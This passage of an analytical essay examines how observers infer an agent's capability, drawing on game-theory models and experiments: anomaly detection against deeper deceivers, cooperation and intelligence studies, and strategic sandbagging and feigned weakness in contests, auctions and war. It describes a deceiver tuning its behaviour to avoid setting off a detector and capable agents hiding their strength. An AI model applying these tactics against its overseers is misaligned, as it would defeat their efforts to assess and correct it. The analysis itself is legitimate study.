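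Hägele and colleagues also report a survey in which one group of people ranked various AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by incoherence. Those ranked more intelligent by the first group tended to be ranked less coherent by the second. But these rankings are impressions, and an organisation that does many things may look incoherent to an outsider who understands only a few of them.

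An observer who can repeat a situation can also check whether a strange action recurs. If the agent does the same thing every time, the action follows from its rule, though the rule may be a bad one. If the action changes between attempts, it may come from noise or from deliberate randomising, as in matching pennies. Kasparov could not give Deep Blue the same position again to see what it would do.

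### When none of the observer's models fits

An observer can mistake a deeper player's brilliant move for a blunder, as the section on board games explained. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) proposes a partial remedy. A shallow reasoner can't understand a deeper one, but it can notice that none of its models explains the behaviour it sees.

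They tested this on simulated players of a repeated bargaining game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver between 0% and 100% of a sum of money, in steps of 10 percentage points. If the receiver rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The receiver believes the sender is one of three simple types. One type makes random offers, while the other two start low and raise their offers after a rejection, up to a limit. Rejecting low offers leads to higher ones from those two types but only loses money against a random sender, so a receiver who believes the offers are random will accept them all.

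A deeper sender can predict this. It makes a fairly generous first offer, which the two responsive types would almost never make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. The deeper sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

The receiver can't detect the trick with Bayes' rule alone, because the rule only compares the types on the receiver's list with one another. A random sender is equally likely to produce any particular sequence of offers, so no sequence can rule it out. But the chance that a random sender would offer 20% or less eleven times in a row is only about 1 in 1.6 million. The receiver could notice this by checking how well its best explanation fits the offers, as well as whether it fits better than the others.

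Alon and colleagues give the receiver two checks for each type of sender on its list. First, the receiver checks whether the offers look typical of that type. It simulates many sequences of offers from that type, compresses them with gzip, a common program for shrinking files, and sees whether the real sequence shrinks by a similar amount. Repetitive offers shrink more than random ones, so this is a rough test of Kolmogorov complexity. Second, the receiver checks whether its total earnings are within the range it would expect from that type. If every type fails, the receiver concludes that the sender is not on its list and rejects all further offers.

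This threat reduced the sender's advantage. In one setting, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. But the deeper sender knew how the checks worked, so it varied its offers and made some more generous to avoid setting off the alarm. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that an opponent is simple. A later section discusses why an agent might hide its ability.

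False alarms are the other problem. With strict settings, the receiver flagged senders whose offers really were random, and lost money by refusing to deal with them. Lenient settings avoid this but let a deceiver do more without being flagged. Alon and colleagues found no setting that worked best against every kind of sender. They suggest that an overly sensitive alarm could make someone seem paranoid, even if they do not overthink other people's intentions.

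False alarms matter most when deeper deceivers are rare. Suppose 5% of opponents are deeper deceivers, and the alarm goes off for 90% of them but also for 10% of other opponents. After an alarm, the probability that the opponent is a deeper deceiver is only 32%. The other alarms could come from chance, a malfunction, an unfamiliar goal, a mistake in the observer's models, or an opponent who is simpler than expected, because a receiver in this framework models only opponents exactly one level below itself.

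Untypical actions show only that the observer's list is incomplete. If the observer also keeps earning less than expected while the opponent earns more, a malfunction becomes less likely, because random errors don't tend to benefit the agent that makes them. Deep Blue's random move would have counted as untypical, but it would not have been evidence of a deeper plan, because Deep Blue was already losing and the move only hastened its defeat.

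Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no alarm with a measure of how well the best model fits. An observer could then watch more closely when the mismatch is small, and quit the game only if it grows large.

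## Does shortsighted cooperation signal limited capability?

A selfish player who considers only the current round of a prisoner's dilemma will defect, because defecting gives her a higher payoff whatever her partner does. Shortsightedness alone therefore doesn't explain cooperation. A player who cooperates may be looking ahead to later rounds, may care about her partner, or may be making a mistake, such as following a habit that doesn't suit the game.

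Kindness and mistakes can both produce shortsighted cooperation, but only mistakes suggest limited capability. To interpret a player's cooperation, the observer has to know whether a selfish player who looked ahead would have cooperated too.

### When cooperation pays

Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects for the rest of the game, a strategy known as grim trigger. If δ is the continuation probability, the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Steady cooperation earns 3 points per round, while steady defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good if

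3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

The top of the fraction is the immediate gain from defecting, and the bottom is how far the defector's payoff falls once the partner retaliates. If δ is 0.3, cooperation earns 4.3 points on average and defection earns 5.4, so a selfish player will defect whether or not they look ahead.

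The harshest punishment for a defection is to defect forever, so when δ is below 0.5, no threat of retaliation can make steady cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. Above 0.5, the best choice depends on the partner. Against someone who always defects, or someone who always cooperates, defecting is better at any δ. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger with probability q and otherwise always defects. If δ is 0.9, playing grim trigger beats always defecting as long as q is above 6%, but if δ is 0.6, q has to be above 50%. A capable player may therefore defect even when the game is likely to continue, because she doubts that her partner will cooperate.

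### Games with a known last round

Backward induction, the argument for defecting in every round of a game of known length, starts from the last round and works back. Each step back depends on what the player expects of her partner. In a ten-round game against grim trigger, cooperating throughout earns 30 points, and defecting only in the tenth round earns 32. If the partner also plans to defect in the tenth round, defecting from the ninth round on earns 30, compared with 28 for waiting until the tenth. If the partner plans to start in the ninth, the player does best to start in the eighth, and so on.

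A player who starts to defect in round eight may have reasoned three steps and stopped. Or she may be able to reason without limit but expect her partner to stop after two, as with a guess of 22 in the guessing game. Reasoning all the way back doesn't necessarily earn more. Two players who defect from the start earn 10 points each, while two who stop after the first step earn 28 each.

There is some evidence that backward reasoning reduces cooperation. In the centipede game, two players take turns either ending the game and taking the larger share of a growing pot, or passing and letting it grow. Backward induction, which means reasoning from the last move to the first, implies ending the game at once. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) cites a 2009 experiment by Palacios-Huerta and Volij in which people who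 were better at backward induction played closer to this prediction. Passing was therefore evidence of weaker backward reasoning. But *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2023) notes that other participants also came closer to the prediction when they faced professional chess players. Their own ability had not changed, so some of their passing must have been due to what they expected of their opponents.

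Cooperation can survive a known last round in at least three ways, and only one of them requires limited capability.

Players may cooperate because they cannot count the rounds. In 1985, Abraham Neyman studied players modelled as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states. Each state prescribes an action, and the partner's action determines the next state. Grim trigger needs two states, one that cooperates and one that defects. A machine that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth needs ten, because it has to keep track of the round. A machine with nine states cannot wait past round nine to defect for the first time, so defecting against grim trigger earns it at most 24 + 5 + 1 = 30 points, the same as cooperating throughout. If both players are limited to nine states, it is therefore an equilibrium for both to play grim trigger, and they cooperate in all ten rounds.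 Neyman proved that limits of this kind can sustain cooperation in finite games. An observer could test whether a player is limited in this way by telling it when the last round has arrived.

Players may also cooperate to build a reputation. Suppose again that a partner either plays grim trigger or always defects, and that the game has ten rounds. A player can cooperate until the partner defects or the last round arrives, and defect from then on. This earns 32 points against grim trigger and 9 against a constant defector. Defecting throughout earns 14 and 10, respectively. Starting with cooperation is therefore better if the chance of meeting grim trigger is above 1 in 19, or about 5%. In a game of 100 rounds, the chance only has to be above 0.5%.

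A selfish player has a reason to imitate a grim-trigger player, because defecting early would reveal that he is selfish and end a profitable relationship. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in 1982 that even a small chance that a player is committed to conditional cooperation can sustain cooperation through most of a long game, with selfish players defecting only near the end. This kind of cooperation takes foresight and a model of what the partner believes, so it is, if anything, a sign of high capability.

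Finally, players may be kind. If a player values each of her partner's points at two-thirds of her own or more, she does at least as well by cooperating in every round, including the last, whatever the partner does. She doesn't need to look ahead to see this, but she may still be able to look ahead.

All three types of player cooperate in the early rounds, so the observer learns little from their actions. In the last round, the observer can tell the reputation builder from the other two, but still can't tell the player who can't count from the kind one.

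Cooperation can go with higher intelligence even when there are no later rounds. Proto and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Burks and colleagues with a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, who can return some of it. People with higher IQ scores sent more. When they moved second, they also returned more to generous partners and less to ungenerous ones. Backward induction predicts that selfish players will send and return nothing, so an observer who took generosity as a failure to reason would have ranked the people with higher IQ scores as less intelligent.

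### Do more intelligent groups cooperate more?

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2015), in *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested how intelligence affects cooperation when the game has no fixed end. They gave 130 people at the University of Warwick a Raven test, in which people complete visual patterns, and split them at about the median score. Two days later, each half played many repeated prisoner's dilemmas among themselves, with a new partner for each game. The participants did not know how they had been grouped. After each round, the game had a 0.75 probability of continuing. Mutual cooperation paid each player 48 units and mutual defection 25, while a lone defector got 50 and a lone cooperator 12.

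The high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated about equally often in the first 20 rounds. Cooperation then rose in the high-scoring groups until almost everyone cooperated, while it declined slightly in the low-scoring groups. Over all games, the high scorers opened with cooperation nearly 80% of the time, compared with just over 50% for the low scorers.

In this setting, cooperation was evidence of higher ability. If an observer initially thought a player equally likely to come from either group, seeing the player open by cooperating would raise the probability that the player came from the high-scoring group to about 62%, and seeing the player open by defecting would lower it to about 29%. In the first games, the observer would have learned nothing from either choice. Both groups were mostly university students, so a "low" score here is not low in the general population.

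The researchers also estimated which strategies the players used:

| Strategy | High scorers, first five games (%) | Low scorers, first five games (%) | High scorers, last five games (%) | Low scorers, last five games (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 34 | 34 | 4 | 51 |
| Grim trigger | 66 | 22 | 37 | 15 |
| Tit for tat (copy the partner's last move) | 0 | 35 | 30 | 30 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
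| Other | 0 | 1 | 20 | 0 |

The clearest difference is in constant defection, which was nearly absent among high scorers. Always cooperating, the strategy that best fits the idea of unthinking cooperation, was rare in both groups. The differences in its estimates are within the margins of error, so they neither support nor refute the claim.

### Why did the groups diverge?

The longer 2016 study included more sessions and other games. With a continuation probability of 0.75, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma eventually reached 80–90% in high-scoring groups and stayed around 40% in low-scoring ones. Much of the gap came from players in the low-scoring groups who defected right after both partners had cooperated. Proto and colleagues compare these defections to goal neglect, in which a person can state a rule but fails to apply it. Small differences in how often people returned their partner's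 cooperation built up over the session.

Both groups soon cooperated in a repeated stag hunt, where two players do best if both hunt the stag, and they kept doing so. This suggests that the low scorers understood the value of working together. Someone who abandons a stag hunt loses immediately, whereas someone who abandons cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma gains 2 units first and loses more later. The groups therefore differed mainly when cooperation required them to resist an immediate gain.

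In the 2015 experiment, high scorers took about two seconds longer to defect than to cooperate, while low scorers took about equally long for both. For high scorers, cooperation had apparently become a habit, and defection required more thought. An observer who took their quick cooperation as a sign that they had not considered the future would have been wrong, because they had already learned that cooperating helped them in later rounds and no longer needed to work it out each time.

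### What happened when the future mattered less

To test whether intelligent people simply like to cooperate, Proto and colleagues had another 60 people play with a continuation probability of 0.5. Cooperation declined in both groups, so high scorers did not cooperate unconditionally.

High scorers may have stopped cooperating because cooperation had become riskier and the possible gain no longer justified the risk. If a partner either plays grim trigger or always defects, opening with cooperation is the better choice at 0.75 when the chance of grim trigger is above 16%, but at 0.5 that chance has to be above 38%. The threshold for cooperation doesn't explain the decline. With these payoffs it is (50 − 48) / (50 − 25) = 0.08, so cooperating with a grim-trigger partner is the better choice at both 0.5 and 0.75.

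In these sessions, low scorers cooperated somewhat more than high scorers. In the first 20 rounds, low scorers cooperated 16.3% of the time and high scorers 11.9% in the two groups that did not know how they had been formed. In the two groups that did know, the figures were 29.9% and 16.9%. Some low scorers kept cooperating for most of the session after their partners had defected. Their persistence is the best support these experiments provide for the claim, because cooperation was not benefiting these players and they were slow to respond.

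This is still weak support. Cooperation favours the low-scoring group by only 1.4 to 1 in the first pair of groups and 1.8 to 1 in the second, and each figure comes from a single session. One session also ended early because a participant shouted "Lets Cooperate!" When Proto and colleagues later reported more sessions at 0.5, cooperation was low and similar in both groups, except in one high-scoring session where it increased. High scorers no longer cooperated much more than low scorers, as they had at 0.75, but low scorers did not reliably cooperate more either.

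### Mixed groups and known scores

How often people cooperate also depends on who their partners are. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, compared 108 people in Heidelberg in groups separated by ability with 106 in mixed groups. The payoffs were the same and the continuation probability was again 0.75. In the first 20 games, low-scoring groups cooperated about 22% less often than mixed groups, and high-scoring groups about 10% more often. Later, the mixed groups caught up with the high-scoring groups, but the low-scoring groups stayed behind.

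Low scorers cooperated more when they played with high scorers, and the researchers conclude that the low scorers learned from them. An observer who judged ability only by how much people cooperated would have overestimated low scorers in mixed groups or underestimated them in separated ones.

In mixed groups, high scorers became harsher and were less likely to cooperate again after a partner defected. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which less able players make more errors in carrying out their strategy, such as forgetting their next planned move. As errors become more common in a population, harsher strategies do better. A player who refuses to forgive can therefore be a capable one responding to unreliable partners.

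Players in these experiments had to infer their partner's ability from the game, whereas Lambrecht and colleagues gave some players information about it directly. A hundred people played 26 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and those in the disclosure condition saw their own Raven score and a narrow range that contained their partner's. Players who scored higher than their partner were about 12.5 percentage points less likely to open with cooperation when they knew this. The reduction was larger when the scores were further apart.

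The evidence for players with the lower score is mixed. They opened with cooperation slightly less often, though this could be due to chance. But estimates of their strategies suggest that they were less likely to defect constantly and that they trusted their partners more. They also earned about 2.3 units less in opening rounds because they cooperated more often with partners who defected.

Telling people a partner's score doesn't change their own ability, so the drop in cooperation among the higher scorers must have come from their beliefs. A capable player may defect because she has a low opinion of the observer she is playing against. If she later cooperates, she may have raised that opinion.

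### Strategies and beliefs

The players in these experiments could choose a good strategy and then carry it out badly. Gill and Rosokha (*Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games*, 2026) separated choice from execution by having people choose a strategy for the whole game, which a computer then carried out. At Purdue University, 394 students played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another. At the start of each game, they picked one of ten strategies. In the first and last games, they also estimated how many of the other players had picked each strategy.

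Cognitive ability did not predict cooperation in these data, which fits the idea that the gap between the Warwick groups came largely from errors in carrying out strategies. Once a computer had removed those errors, cooperation by itself was not evidence of ability.

Gill and Rosokha applied level-k reasoning to whole strategies, starting from a level-0 player who picks one of the ten at random. They needed the students' stated beliefs to tell the levels apart. For example, if joint cooperation pays little, one student may always defect because she expects others to choose strategies at random, and another because she expects everyone to defect. The two students act identically, but the first reasons at level 1 and the second at level 2.

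Joint cooperation paid 32, 40 or 48 units, depending on the session, while the other payoffs matched those in the Warwick experiments. The threshold for cooperation with a grim-trigger partner is 0.72 if joint cooperation pays 32 units and 0.08 if it pays 48. Both are below 0.75, but the first only just. In the first game, students chose the two simplest strategies with these frequencies:

| Strategy | Payoff from joint cooperation | Level 1 (%) | Level 2 (%) | Neither (%) |
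|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 32 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Always cooperate | 48 | 15 | 36 | 2 |
| Always defect | 32 | 27 | 84 | 9 |
| Always defect | 48 | 0 | 0 | 39 |

When joint cooperation paid least, only students who fitted neither level chose to always cooperate. When it paid most, level-2 students were the most likely to choose this strategy. They expected most partners to begin by cooperating, and against a partner who never defects first, always cooperating earns as much as grim trigger. Always cooperating can therefore suggest poor reasoning in one game and good reasoning in another.

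These figures overstate how well an observer could do, because the classification is partly circular. Students counted as level 1 or 2 only if they picked a strategy that did reasonably well given their beliefs, so those who chose badly fell into the "neither" group by definition. That group may also include people who reasoned well in some other way. The evidence linking level to ability is firmer. Among students who clearly fitted one level, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a pattern test were 9 percentage points more likely to be at level 2. Experience had a larger effect, since students were 22 percentage points more likely to be at level 2 in the last game than in the first.

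### How many rounds ahead does a player plan?

In level-k reasoning, a player's level measures how deeply she thinks about others, not how far ahead she plans. She could expect her partner to be clever and still plan only for the next round. *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2015) presents a way to estimate how far ahead people plan in a repeated trust game.

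In the version described in *Biosensor Approach to Psychopathology Classification*, an investor receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and can send any part of them to a trustee. The trustee receives triple the amount sent and decides how much to return. Both players know the rules.

*Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later* describes a model in which a player calculates what each option will earn over a certain number of future rounds, called the planning horizon, and uses default values for later rounds. She also models her partner, who she assumes reasons one level below her. Hula and colleagues point out that behaviour in such games also depends on how much each player cares about fairness and what each believes about the other's sense of fairness.

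Suppose a wary investor sends 4 units per round, which become 12, and will send all 20, which become 60, only after the trustee has returned everything three times in a row. A selfish trustee who looks three rounds ahead keeps the money, because keeping it earns 36 units over those rounds and returning it earns none. One who looks four rounds ahead returns everything three times and then keeps the 60, because keeping 12 in each round would earn only 48. If these trustees ignore everything beyond their horizon, an observer can tell from the first three rounds whether a selfish trustee plans at least four rounds ahead.

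With a more trusting investor, the same trustees may behave the same way. Suppose the investor keeps sending 20 units, which become 60, as long as the trustee returned 30 in the previous round. Returning 30 now and keeping all 60 next round earns the trustee 90, while keeping all 60 now earns only 60. A trustee who looks two rounds ahead will return the money until the last round, just like one who looks ten rounds ahead. Cooperation in this game would show only that a selfish trustee looks at least two rounds ahead.

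A fair-minded trustee can also return money without looking ahead. An observer who ignores fairness would mistake this for planning, which is the opposite of the error in the claim. The childhood study estimated that adults who had taken part in an early-childhood programme planned further ahead in the trust game. Such an estimate is closer to a lower bound on ability, as it is with planning depth in board games.

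### Tests that separate foresight from habit

An observer can learn more by changing the game than by watching more cooperation. The observer can lower the continuation probability, announce the last round, or defect once and watch the response. The table shows what different players would do in the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. It assumes that the selfish planner expects her partner to retaliate and that the other players' motives or habits don't change during the game.

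| Why the player cooperates | Continuation probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3 | Observer announces the last round | Observer defects once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish and looks ahead | Stops cooperating | Defects by the last round | Usually retaliates |
| Follows grim trigger or tit for tat by habit | Continues | Continues | Retaliates |
| Is kind to partners who cooperate | Continues | Continues | Retaliates |
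| Always cooperates by habit | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Is kind to everyone | Continues | Continues | Continues |

People appear to respond to changes like these. Both Warwick groups cooperated less when another round was less likely. In earlier experiments reviewed by Proto and colleagues, people also cooperated substantially less in games with a fixed end than in games that ended at random.

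Retaliation is the least informative response, because even a two-state automaton can retaliate. It rules out unconditional cooperation but does not show that the player is looking ahead. The observer can also lose many points by running the test. If δ is 0.9 and the partner plays grim trigger, the observer loses 16 points on average by defecting, even if they respond optimally by defecting for the rest of the game. If the partner plays tit for tat and the observer goes straight back to cooperating, the observer loses only 0.7 points. If the partner always cooperates, the observer gains 2 points. The observer doesn't know in advance which of these strategies the partner is using.

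An observer outside a laboratory usually can't control the chance that a relationship will continue, but sometimes that chance changes, as when a supplier learns that a customer is about to move away. If the supplier had been giving good service to keep the customer's future business, the service may get worse. If the service stays good, the supplier may be acting from habit or kindness, or may care about a reputation with other customers.

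Cooperation that continues through all three tests is better evidence of limited foresight than cooperation alone. Suppose half of all players are strong. Among strong players, 90% are selfish and look ahead, and the other 10% are kind to everyone. Among weak players, 40% always cooperate and 60% always defect. When the continuation probability is 0.9, all strong players cooperate with a partner they trust, so cooperation raises the probability that a player is strong from 50% to 71%. But only 10% of strong players cooperate through all three tests, compared with 40% of weak players, so a player who does this has only a 20% probability of being strong.

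In the first section's example, attacking a rival was worthwhile only if the probability that the rival was strong was below one third, so an observer with these numbers should attack. But this holds only if fewer than 20% of strong players are kind to everyone. If 30% were, the probability that the rival was strong would be 43%, and the observer should stay on guard.

Kindness could still explain the cooperation, because it changes what the player wants, not how well she plans. A kind player may foresee every consequence of cooperating in the last round and still prefer it. Repeating the three tests does not remove this ambiguity, which also exists among the pairs of planner and goal in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

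In experiments by Proto and colleagues, high and low scorers were about equally likely to say that they cooperated because it felt right or made them feel nice. The researchers also grouped other participants by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust and altruism. Agreeableness increased cooperation at first, but the effect faded with experience. Kindness therefore explains cooperation in the first few games better than it explains cooperation that persists in a long session, at least among players like these.

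An observer can also test whether the player cooperates out of kindness by having her play against a computer program whose points go to nobody, with the same payoffs and the same three tests. If she now defects when cooperation no longer raises her score, her earlier cooperation probably came from concern for her partner, and she has shown that she can look ahead. If she still cooperates after the program defects, and in a round she knows is the last, limited foresight becomes more likely. She may also have misunderstood the instructions or doubted that the points went to nobody, so the observer should check both first.

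## When does a capable agent gain by looking weak?

In the bargaining game from the section on confusing behaviour, the deeper sender earned more because the receiver mistook it for a random sender. To fool the receiver, it first had to make a generous offer. An agent usually has to give something up to look weak, because it can't use its strength while hiding it.

### The basic trade-off

Suppose a strong agent meets the same rival twice. In the first round he can use his full strength or act as a weak agent would. Let c be what he gives up in the first round by acting weak. Let g be how much more he earns in the second round from a rival who thinks he is weak than from one who knows he is strong. If δ is the continuation probability, hiding pays when

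δ · g > c

δ is smaller when he values later gains less relative to immediate ones. Suppose full strength earns him 3 in the first round and acting weak earns 1, so c is 2. In the second round he earns 6 from an unprepared rival and 2 from a prepared one, so g is 4. If δ is 0.9, the later gain is worth 3.6 to him now, more than the 2 he loses by hiding. If δ is 0.4, it is worth only 1.6, so he should use his full strength at once.

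This calculation assumes that the rival believes what she sees. But a rival who knows the payoffs can do the same calculation and will suspect that a weak-looking agent is hiding. Suppose weak agents can't act strong, and that preparing costs the rival 3 but saves her 8 if the agent is strong. She should then prepare if the probability that he is strong is above 3/8, or 37.5%. Depending on δ and the share of strong agents, the game has one of three kinds of equilibrium:

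- In a separating equilibrium, strong and weak agents act differently, so the action reveals the type. This happens if δ is 0.4, because hiding doesn't pay.
- In a pooling equilibrium, both types act alike and the rival learns nothing. This happens if δ is 0.9 and 30% of agents are strong. They all hide, the rival still thinks there is a 30% chance of strength, and she doesn't prepare.
- In a partly mixed equilibrium, at least one type chooses at random, so the action is some evidence of type but not proof. This happens if δ is 0.9 and half of agents are strong.

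With half of agents strong, they can't all hide, because the rival would then put the chance of strength at 50% and prepare anyway. Nor can they all show their strength, because she would then trust every weak-looking agent, and hiding would pay. If p is the share of strong agents and h is the probability that a strong agent hides, Bayes' rule gives

P(strong | looks weak) = p · h / (p · h + 1 − p)

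If h is 60%, this is 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%, which makes the rival indifferent between preparing and not preparing. After a weak-looking action, she stays unprepared with probability 5/9. The expected gain from hiding is then 0.9 × 4 × 5/9 = 2, which equals what the strong agent loses by hiding, so it is indifferent between hiding and not hiding.

The likelihood ratio of a weak-looking action is therefore 0.6. An observer who ignored the possibility of hiding would put the chance of strength at zero. In the first section's example, where attacking was worthwhile only if the chance of strength was below one third, that observer would attack, even though the chance of 37.5% is too high to justify it.

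### Holding back in contests

Economists call a competition a "contest" if rivals put effort into winning a prize and the losers can't recover that effort, as in lawsuits and election campaigns. In *Repeated Contests with Asymmetric Information*, Münster (2009) studied contestants who meet repeatedly and can see each other's effort. Able contestants sometimes make little effort in an early round so that their opponents will think they have little ability. This reduces total effort and leaves the contestants better off than they would be in two unrelated contests, but the prize sometimes goes to someone who values it less than a rival does.

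In *Two-Stage Contests with Private Information*, Kubitz (2023) found that when the highest effort always wins, low-ability contestants prefer to look strong and high-ability contestants prefer to look weak. The only symmetric equilibrium is partly mixed in the first stage. But greater output in that stage never lowers the others' estimate of a contestant's ability, so an observer of these contests can still treat high output as a sign of high ability, or at least not as a sign of low ability.

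Whether a strong contestant gains by looking weak also depends on the rival. Catepillán, Figueroa and Lemus (2025), in *Signaling in dynamic contests with heterogeneous rivals*, analyse a challenger whose strength is private and a rival whose strength everyone knows. If effort costs weak players twice as much as strong ones, their model implies these average earnings for the challenger, after subtracting the cost of effort, as a percentage of the prize:

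| Challenger and rival | Rival is sure he is weak | Rival thinks strong and weak equally likely | Rival is sure he is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong challenger, strong rival | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Strong challenger, weak rival | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Weak challenger, strong rival | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak challenger, weak rival | 0 | 25 | 50 |

In this model, each half of Sun Tzu's advice to appear weak when strong and strong when weak works against only one kind of rival. A strong challenger gains by looking weak to a strong rival, who relaxes when expecting a weak opponent. A weak challenger gains by looking strong to a weak rival, who becomes discouraged when expecting a strong opponent.

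Catepillán and colleagues then let the challenger face two rivals in turn. The second rival sees only whether he won or lost the first contest, not how hard he tried. A strong challenger who will meet a strong rival next tries less hard in the first contest so that he loses it more often. If the first rival is weak, she responds by trying harder, and the challenger loses more in the first contest than he gains in the second. He would prefer to face both rivals at the same time, when the second has no result to learn from. When he has to face them in turn, he can't convincingly promise to try his hardest in the first contest, so being able to hide his strength leaves him worse off.

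### Bluffing and sandbagging in an auction

Hörner and Sahuguet (2007), in *Costly Signalling in Auctions*, show that the same agent can gain from looking very strong or very weak. In their auction, each bidder's hidden type is how much they value the prize. This works like strength in a contest, because a bidder who values the prize twice as much can afford to pay twice as much for it.

In their main example, the first bidder opens with either 0 or a "jump bid" of 0.1. His rival sees the opening bid but not how much he values the prize. If he makes the jump bid, she must match it or quit. If she stays in, both then submit one more bid simultaneously, and the higher bid wins. Both players pay all their bids, even the loser. In the equilibrium that Hörner and Sahuguet describe, the first bidder opens as follows:

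| Value of the prize to the first bidder | Share of first bidders | Opening bid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.1, but gives up if the rival matches it |
| 1 | 80% | 0.1 seven times out of eight, otherwise 0 |

The middle type bluffs. The high type sometimes opens with 0, which Hörner and Sahuguet call sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's capability). A jump bid makes the rival quit 40% of the time, but if she stays, the bidding can go up to 1. After an opening bid of 0, nobody bids more than 0.7. These advantages cancel out, so the high type earns 0.3 on average with either opening. In another equilibrium, where everyone opens with 0, he earns only 0.135.

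An opening bid of 0 lowers the probability that the first bidder is the high type only from 80% to 50%, because low types and sandbagging high types each make up 10% of first bidders. A jump bid raises that probability from 80% to 87.5%. The middle type makes the boldest opening bids, so an observer who ranked bidders by boldness would get the order wrong.

Sandbagging works only if the rival bids less against an opponent she thinks is weak. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best to bid what the prize is worth to her, whatever she thinks of the others, so nobody gains by looking weak. Fooling a rival who always bids last doesn't help either, because she can see how much she needs to bid. In poker, by contrast, a player with a strong hand wants opponents to bet more. In the poker game that Hörner and Sahuguet compare with their auction,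 players with the best and worst hands therefore bet high, and those in between bet low.

### Feigned weakness in war

In the autumn of 1950, US leaders deciding whether to send United Nations forces through North Korea had to judge whether China would intervene. According to Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2009), they concluded that the risk was negligible, partly because they saw none of the preparations that China would need for a war. In late November, US commanders in the region estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 UN troops. Over 300,000 Chinese soldiers had actually crossed into North Korea unseen, marching along mountain roads, hiding during the day and standing still if an aircraft appeared. The UN offensive began on 24 November, and the Chinese army defeated it.

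It seems strange that China hid an army that might have deterred the advance, if it wanted to deter it. Slantchev explains this with a model in which a strong player wants his rival to think he is strong while they bargain, but weak if they fight. Player 1 demands a share of a prize worth 1. Player 2 sees the demand but not Player 1's strength. If she rejects the demand, she decides whether to arm, and then they fight for the whole prize.

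Suppose a strong player 1 wins 90% of the time if she has not armed and 65% if she has. A weak one wins 10% and 5% of the time, respectively. Fighting costs each side 0.05, and arming costs player 2 another 0.125. Arming raises her chance of winning by 25 percentage points against a strong opponent and by 5 against a weak one, so she should arm if the probability that he is strong is above 37.5%, as in the first example. If strong and weak are equally likely, the model has an equilibrium with these actions:

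| Player 1's demand | Who makes it | Player 2's response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Every weak player, and strong players 60% of the time | Rejects it half the time, and fights unarmed |
| 0.825 | Strong players 40% of the time | Rejects it 78% of the time, and arms before fighting |

A strong player earns 0.65 on average from either demand. The small demand gives him a worse deal if his opponent accepts it, but if she rejects it, he wins the war 90% of the time instead of 65%. An observer who took the small demand as proof of weakness would be wrong 37.5% of the time.

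The model has other equilibria, including one in which the demand reveals player 1's strength. Slantchev considers the ones with feigned weakness more plausible. In these, a strong player hides with probability

h = (1 − p) · q / (p · (1 − q))

where p is the initial probability that he is strong, and q is the probability above which player 2 arms. The more she suspects strength from the start, the less often he hides. If p is 75% instead of 50%, he hides only 20% of the time.

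A strong player also hides less often when surprise gives him a larger advantage, because his rival then has more reason to arm as a precaution. Suppose her arming reduced his chance of winning to 55% instead of 65%. She would arm whenever the probability that he was strong was above 25%, and he would hide only a third of the time. If arming became more expensive, she would need more evidence of his strength before she armed, and he would hide more often.

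The model shows that China could have preferred a deal to a war and still hidden its army, but one case can't confirm this explanation. According to Slantchev, some historians argue that China's threats were credible and that US leaders wrongly dismissed them, while others argue that China wanted to fight. A state that wanted war would also have hidden its army, so the secrecy alone doesn't show whether China preferred a deal or a war.

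### How much should an informed player reveal?

In the models so far, the agent chooses between looking strong and looking weak. In the 1960s, the mathematicians Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied a more general problem, in which a player knows something his opponent doesn't and can reveal it by using it. Their theory covers zero-sum games that two players repeat many times. Chance picks one of two states at the start, and only the informed player learns which. His opponent sees his choices but not the payoffs.

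In the following game, the informed player chooses top or bottom, his opponent chooses left or right, and the numbers are what he wins from her in each round:

| Informed player's choice | State one, left | State one, right | State two, left | State two, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the informed player uses his knowledge openly, he always chooses top in state one and bottom in state two. His opponent soon works out the state and then chooses right in state one and left in state two. From then on the informed player wins nothing, so his long-run average payoff is 0.

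He can instead ignore what he knows. Let p be the probability of state one. If he chooses top with probability 1 − p in both states, his choices reveal nothing about the state. When his opponent chooses left, he wins if the state is one and he chooses top, which has probability p(1 − p). When she chooses right, he wins if the state is two and he chooses bottom, which has the same probability. If the two states are equally likely, he therefore wins 1/4 per round on average, whatever she does.

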